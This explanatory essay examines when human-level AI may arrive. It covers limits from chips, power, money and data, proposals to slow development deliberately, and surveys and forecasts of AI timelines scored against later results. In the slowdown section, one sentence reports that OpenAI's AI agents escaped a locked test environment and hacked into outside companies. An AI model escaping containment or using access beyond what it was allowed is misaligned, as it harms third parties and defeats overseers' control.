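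The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

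This can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a company has a tenth of the world's AI compute and grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold. Its share grows 1.6-fold a year, so it would have 41% after three years and need more than the world's total by the end of the fifth. Two such companies would run out of chips to buy after about three and a half years.

Memory is one of the scarcest parts. According to a forecast from the market researcher IDC, which Android Authority reported in December 2026, supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. Diverting the other half from phones and computers would double AI's supply only once more. After that, manufacturers would have to build new factories, which takes years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also lists a shortage of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one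 unit.

Counting arithmetic operations may overstate the shortage. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips suit that work better. Companies run agents to train them by reinforcement learning and to help with research, so both activities can grow faster than chip sales suggest.

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would also soon slow the growth of training compute. Each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and using the result, and investors want to see returns before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars. At fourfold yearly growth, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If each increase added a year to the lead time, it would take 32 months instead, and yearly growth would fall to about 2.4-fold.

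The largest data centres had not shown this slowdown by mid-2026. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

### Electricity and money

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) says their demand could double by 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that this growth could strain power grids. The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI. It says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that some will never be built.

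The IEA's projection implies that computing power will grow much more slowly than it does today. Suppose AI used 150 terawatt-hours in 2025. Three quarters of the projected increase to 1,000 terawatt-hours would add about 390, so AI's consumption would grow 3.6-fold in five years, or 1.29-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that each unit of power capacity gives about a third more computing each year. At these rates, computing power could grow about 1.7-fold a year. If AI used only 75 terawatt-hours in 2025, computing power could grow 1.9-fold a year, still well below today's 2.5-fold. Either growth will slow before 2030, or the IEA's projection is too low, or chips' efficiency will improve faster than it has been.

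Companies can partly make up for a power shortage by building their own generators, or by giving training a larger share of their chips and serving fewer customers. Local opposition also makes it harder to find sites for data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. A company can often build elsewhere, but each refusal delays the project.

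Money may also run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute by then, up from $433 million in 2023. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to $640 billion, about 2% of the American economy.

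How long investors will pay for this depends on what AI earns. If models stop improving, investors will probably stop paying, which would delay human-level AI further. But they will have a strong reason to pay for the last few doublings if models come close to replacing office workers.

### Data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that companies would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. Compared with a model trained on ten trillion words (about 13 trillion tokens), a model trained on the whole stock would need 22 times as much text and about 500 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes four and a half years. The usable stock is smaller, since developers discard much of the text.

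Instead of human-written text, developers can use text that other models have written, or put a model in practice environments, such as simulated software projects, that score its attempts. Neither has a fixed supply, but practice on long tasks takes time. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds, each of which must finish before the next begins. It would last five and a half months if the AI needs four hours for a task, and five and a half years if it needs two days. More chips allow more attempts in each round but don't make the rounds shorter. Developers can save time by overlapping the rounds or using shorter tasks, though shorter tasks may not teach a model to manage a long project.

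Epoch AI also examined in 2024 whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by then, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. Known training runs are far below that size. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach 10²⁶ operations, and even from 10²⁶, fourfold yearly growth would give only 2.6 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2030. Limits on total compute, which companies also need for experiments and customers, now look more pressing than the study's limits on a single run.

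### How long a delay?

Suppose human-level AI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's best models have, and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the main estimate by Ho and colleagues. If physical compute grows *c*-fold a year, the wait in years is

ln 1,000 ÷ (ln *c* + ln 6).

The middle column of the table uses this formula. The last column assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

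| Yearly growth in compute | Wait if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year | Wait if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2-fold | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 years | 7.4 years |
| None | 3.9 years | Perhaps 34 years |

If only chips slow down, the delay is small. Even if compute stops growing, the wait is less than two years longer, because most of the progress comes from algorithms.

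The middle column is too optimistic if researchers need more and more compute to find better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and on how much harder ideas become to find. When compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to it. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of both parts of effective compute and doubles the wait.

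If compute stops growing, algorithms in this model keep improving, but more and more slowly. The 34 years in the table is based on the assumption that a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the rate of further improvement. Nobody knows how large a gain it really takes to halve the rate, so the wait could be much shorter or longer.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delays the date at which AI has a 50% chance of finishing a one-month task from 2029 to 2033, and the date for an 80% chance by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the work needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

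Their evidence for the theory is limited. They compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that the algorithms stayed the same while the compute varied. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, but levelled off slightly among the largest models. If that levelling is real, delays would be even longer.

Progress since then has been faster than the model implied. The model's seven-month trend would have taken AI from o3's 110 minutes to a working week in late 2027, but METR reported models finishing week-long tasks in November 2026. METR also estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, though training compute had not grown faster. That is hard to explain if progress is strictly proportional to compute, unless Anthropic sharply increased its compute for experiments.

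AI's own research labour is a likely explanation. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth slows progress by about 45%, rather than 50%, if human researchers also contribute and their numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. If AI made research labour grow tenfold a year, and compute had been growing fourfold before the halving, their formula would give a slowdown of only about 28%. The true delay probably lies between the two columns if labour can partly replace compute.

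### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask for an international effort but don't demand an immediate slowdown (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

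A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had become the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he wants speed limits to keep AI's self-improvement under control. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports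 that Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards.

Such a wait would delay human-level AI by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 90-day wait, researchers with the old model do what would have taken 60 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. Over four generations, they lose four months. If each wait is 14 days, they lose less than three weeks in total.

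The rule has more effect if AI begins to build its own successors very quickly. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. Another option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The group assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, bringing the effective total to 10%. If a company now uses 60% of its compute for research, this would cut its effective research compute sixfold. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, making up the loss would take about two years.

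American rules alone probably can't delay human-level AI for long. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in about a year. They are only four to eight months behind, but they would progress more slowly without American models and methods to copy. An international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040.

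Part of such a delay could disappear if the agreement collapsed. If the agreement restricted training but let chip production grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's yearly output of AI computing power would be almost a hundred times larger after five years. If it collapsed then, companies could close much of a thousandfold gap very quickly.

So far, forecasters have little binding policy to account for. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but neither measure limits how fast they can develop AI.

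Stricter rules face strong opposition. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that favour itself (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how this might work. Large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Waiting periods for frontier models burden small firms less directly than certification does, since few of them train such models. But the charge affects the odds that Congress will act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic.

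### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can still give different dates if only one of them allows for a slowdown. Suppose both think that, if nobody slows down, human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029, 60% by the end of 2030 and 65% by the end of 2031. The first forecaster reports this estimate, which has a median of the end of 2029. The second includes a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay arrival by three years, which moves the median to 2031.

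For the end of 2030, the second forecaster's probability is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%,

because with a three-year delay, only the arrivals that would have come by 2027 come by 2030. For the end of 2031, the same calculation gives 55%. The second forecaster's median is therefore around the middle of 2031, a year and a half later than the first's. No benchmark result could settle the difference between them, because they disagree only about what governments and companies will do.

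The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 treats that year as a policy goal, not a forecast. The group's forecasts for full-speed development are still much earlier.

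## What dates do researchers, forecasters and company leaders give?

Predicted dates for human-level AI run from the end of 2026 to 2116. AI researchers gave two of the later dates, 2047 and 2116, in the same survey, so a date means little unless we know who gave it, when, and in answer to what question. The AI Futures Project also states that its dates assume nobody slows down, but most people who make these predictions don't state such assumptions.

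### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The first survey had 352 respondents and the second 738. In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues widened the survey from two conferences to six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers replied.

The main question in the 2023 survey was when HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be feasible. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The pooled forecast from the 1,714 people who answered was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

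Human-level AI had even odds of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier between the first two surveys and 13 years earlier between the last two, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the second shift, because adding new conferences and journals had no notable effect on opinion.

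AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In 2023 the answer to a similar question was 27 years, or 2050, so researchers had become slightly more pessimistic about AI solving such a problem less than two years before it did.

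### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In 2023 another 774 respondents estimated when full automation of labour would be feasible, and their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 should expect them to do every occupation by then too. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

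Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers apparently think that jobs like their own will be among the last to be automated. This counts against the possibility that respondents thought only of physical work when they read "occupations".

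The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an especially difficult job. Those who answered about HLMI did not have to consider specific jobs first. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

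One pair of answers suggests that the word "occupation" makes people more cautious. According to 80,000 Hours, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but a 30% chance of HLMI by the same year, even though HLMI includes AI research and everything else. People may think of a job as more than its tasks, or they may not have thought hard about either question.

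HLMI is closer to what other forecasters mean by AGI, and news reports have quoted its date far more often. Neither fact makes 2047 a better estimate than 2116, which is based on answers from people who had at least considered some particular jobs first.

### Two ways of asking

Half the respondents to the HLMI question gave probabilities for fixed years, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The table shows the median raw answers, from Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts.

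| Fixed years: chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities: wait for HLMI |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years: 10% | For a 10% chance: 5 years |
| Within 20 years: 30% | For a 50% chance: 20 years |
| Within 40 years: 50% | For a 90% chance: 50 years |

One group gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, and the other gives it 50%. The numbers in the question probably influence the answers. Someone who reads "40 years" may treat it as a reasonable time to wait, while someone who has to supply a year may think of a nearer one. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of a group that expected HLMI around 2040 and one that expected it around 2057.

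### Turning thousands of answers into one date

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer, but the overall result hardly changed.

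The choice of average matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead average everyone's probabilities for each future year.

Suppose five people give a 0%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 98% chance of full automation by 2060. The mean is 39%, but the median is 5%. For 2090, they give 0%, 5%, 60%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 53% and the median is 60%. Within the same set of forecasts, the mean rises slowly between the two dates and the median rises suddenly.

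The real answers on full automation look much like this. Many respondents are nearly certain that it will have happened by dates between 2080 and 2100, and many others are nearly certain that it won't have. The mean probability does not reach 80% until the 2840s, a date that mainly reflects the views of the most sceptical respondents. If a quarter of respondents think something will almost certainly not happen for centuries, the mean can't go above about 75% during those centuries, however sure the others are.

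Adamczewski also considers a third method, which multiplies people's odds together and takes a root, giving more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean barely changes but this method gives 1%. The method fails on the survey data because a single answer of zero makes the result zero, and many of the fitted curves are practically at zero or 100%.

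Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in combining the two questions. The combination is hard to defend as a forecast, because at least one of the two sets of answers must be badly wrong, and there is no particular reason to think a date between them is right.

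His more useful finding is how much researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how far their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Who answers, and should we believe them?

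Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and roughly six in seven didn't take part. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts worried that people unconcerned about AI's risks might not open such a survey and would have answered differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part and objected that many questions took the viewpoint of people worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

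Non-response could change the dates a lot. Respondents in the fixed-years group gave HLMI an average 35% chance within 20 years. If everyone who didn't respond would have said 20%, the average for the whole field would be 22%. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but this check can't detect people who didn't respond because of their opinions. Dietterich's complaint was about the questions on risk, and we don't know whether people who share it expect human-level AI later.

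Researchers understand the technology better than most forecasters do. But most researchers work on narrow problems, and writing and reviewing papers gives them little practice in predicting a whole field. Their contradictory answers suggest that many thought about the question for only a few minutes. The survey is good evidence that the field has no agreed date, but weak evidence for 2047, a forecast that is also three years old.

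### The panel that gave 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and at least 264 of them answered. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

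These dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' odds reach 50% in about 2057, as calculated earlier.

Asking when the panel will agree gives the question a clear answer, which a question about AGI itself might never have. But the panel will probably agree only after a qualifying system exists. Suppose a company builds one in 2044 and takes until 2047 to persuade half the panel that the system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation. A panellist who foresaw all this would answer 2047, three years after the system was built. The delay could be longer, because a system fails the test if it falls short in even one occupation. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive system convinced most of them before it met every condition. The institute compares AI with how well people worked in 2025, so the standard won't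 rise as workers get better tools.

Readers have misunderstood the results of the institute's earlier questions about its own panel. In 2025 it asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world was closest to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's own report described this as a 23% chance of that scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the description. The institute corrected the wording after complaints, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*.

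The two statements are different. If every panellist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the average answer is 23%, but nobody thinks a majority could choose it. The average is also 23% if every panellist thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists give the probability of a majority.

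In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. So the panel expected AGI about twenty years later. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every seven months for those twenty years, AI would be doing tasks that take a person more than ten million years. The panellists must therefore expect either that the trend will stop or that AGI requires something the trend doesn't measure, such as the judgement and learning on the job that critics say are missing.

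On average, experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of an AI agreed to be AGI by 2039. Comparing a mean with a median is risky, but some panellists seem to think AI could transform the world without passing the institute's test.

The panel's members answer regularly, explain their reasons and can see how their earlier forecasts turned out. Superforecasters have proved their skill on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of forecasting technology 25 years ahead. The panel answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some members may have changed their minds since.

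### Metaculus and the smaller forecasting groups

In February 2026 the Metaculus forecast, which draws on nearly 2,000 responses, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median estimate was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it was 2031, and over the next year it rose to 2033.

Two other groups have forecast AGI under the same four-part definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Differing definitions can't explain the gap of almost twenty years. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of it, and Samotsvety's interest in AI may explain the rest. People who think AI will soon be very important are more likely to study it, but studying it may also convince them of its importance.

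Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the same doubt applies to them. Combining many forecasts has worked well for near-term political and economic events because individual errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that most forecasters share. The robotics condition also makes 2033 hard to compare with other dates, since a user who expects AI to do all desk work in 2029 could still answer 2033.

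### What company leaders say

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means late 2028 to late 2029. In March 2025 he had said five to ten years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity, a stricter definition than most.

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might fail completely at this goal.

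Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual person by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He had predicted the same for the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that prediction as a miss.

None of these dates is clearly a median estimate. Someone could say powerful AI may be "as little as one or two years" away while giving it a 15% chance by then and even odds only by 2035. Altman's date is a target, and companies often set targets they expect to miss. Summaries like Wladawsky-Berger's, which says industry leaders predict human-level AI by 2026 to 2029, therefore make those leaders sound more certain and more in agreement than they are.

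Company leaders also need to raise money for data centres and recruit talented people, and giving an early date helps with both. However, they know how well their unreleased models perform and how fast those models are improving, while outsiders mostly have to guess. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this private information can matter. A leader might exaggerate and still be closer to the truth than a cautious outsider. Todd thinks most leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress.

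People who work at these companies may also expect faster progress than researchers elsewhere. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about when AI might improve itself, and the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth, and interviews with 25 people can't show which.

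### Why the dates are so far apart

Different definitions can move a date by decades, as with 2047 and 2116, but they don't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a date about twenty years later than Hassabis does. Both tests concern cognitive work, and his is arguably harder. The wording about agreement might explain a few years of the gap. Most of the rest appears to be real disagreement about what happens after AI can reliably do a day's work.

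Choosing better experts would remove only part of the uncertainty. Across all the questions in its first surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who says 2050 usually thinks 2035 and 2070 are quite possible too.

It also matters when a forecast was made, because forecasters often change their minds at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts, including those of Hassabis, Amodei and Metaculus, using roughly the same definition of AGI. From 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasts moved earlier. During 2025, several moved later, including Amodei's and Metaculus's, and only Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved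 earlier.

FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next change. If someone says 2035 today but expects new evidence to persuade them of 2032 by next summer, they already have a reason to give an earlier date. But moving a forecast earlier just because it has been getting earlier can be a mistake. The Metaculus median fell by decades in the five years before early 2025, then moved later over the next twelve months.

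Forecasters who respond to the same news are also not independent. When ten of them bring their dates forward after a striking model comes out, they are all giving their opinions about the same piece of evidence.

The table lists the main dates. The last column gives medians for the surveys and forecasting groups, and statements from the company leaders.

| Source | Test | Date of forecast | Median or stated date |
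|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2016 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis | Both of the above, combined | Autumn 2023 | 2073 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
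| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Four conditions, including robotics | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Demis Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Sam Altman | A true automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028, as a goal |
| Dario Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | January 2026 | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, or considerably later |
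| Elon Musk | Smarter than any individual person | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 2027 |

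## Whose recent forecasts have been closest to what happened?

Nobody can check most of these dates yet, but many of the people who gave them have also made forecasts that can now be checked. In general, those who expected AI to improve quickly have been closest on what it can do, and those who expected little change have been closest on its economic effects. Several well-known people who promised dramatic results by a particular year were too early.

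### Test scores and revenue

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. One of the clearest misses was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 Todd had forecast that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

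Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, was again well above the average but still too low. He forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed in December 2025. The jump was less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's post points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems.

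The panel was also too cautious about the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully four times out of five. It was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking the panel what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

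Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours would give about 3.5 hours by the end of December, so the panel's answers match METR's long-run trend. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to the six hours that Todd forecast and still considered on track in October.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

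Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged how percentages grow. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success.

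Extending a trend still takes judgement about where to start it. The top FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, and was 40.7% at the end of 2025. If the odds of success grew by the same factor in 2026 as they had in the year after o3, the score would reach 60%. Measuring that growth from the score just before o3 instead gives 96%. The second forecast was much closer to what happened, but in 2025 nobody could be sure that o3 wasn't a one-off jump.

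Even so, few people do better than a simple formula. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such a formula tends to predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

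### The failed prediction about mathematics

The largest error was in the December 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a $1 million reward. In the previous year's survey, researchers had thought that even proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 22 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

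AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the later survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The paper comes with a version of the proof that a computer can check. The Innovation Insights reported that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, passed independent verification in November.

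The 2054 median doesn't show what chance researchers gave to 2026, but other forecasters who stated a chance gave a small one. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel's estimate for 2027 was only 10%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard exercises with known answers seemed very different from having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

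Mathematicians were surprised too. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to many other open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction". The surprise fits the forecasts, though people who were unimpressed may have been less likely to write in.

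In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

### Forecasts for 2025

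Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected it. The table gives the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's result | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
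| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

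The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before o3 was announced and others after. The first group's median was about 30% too low and the second group's about 10% too high.

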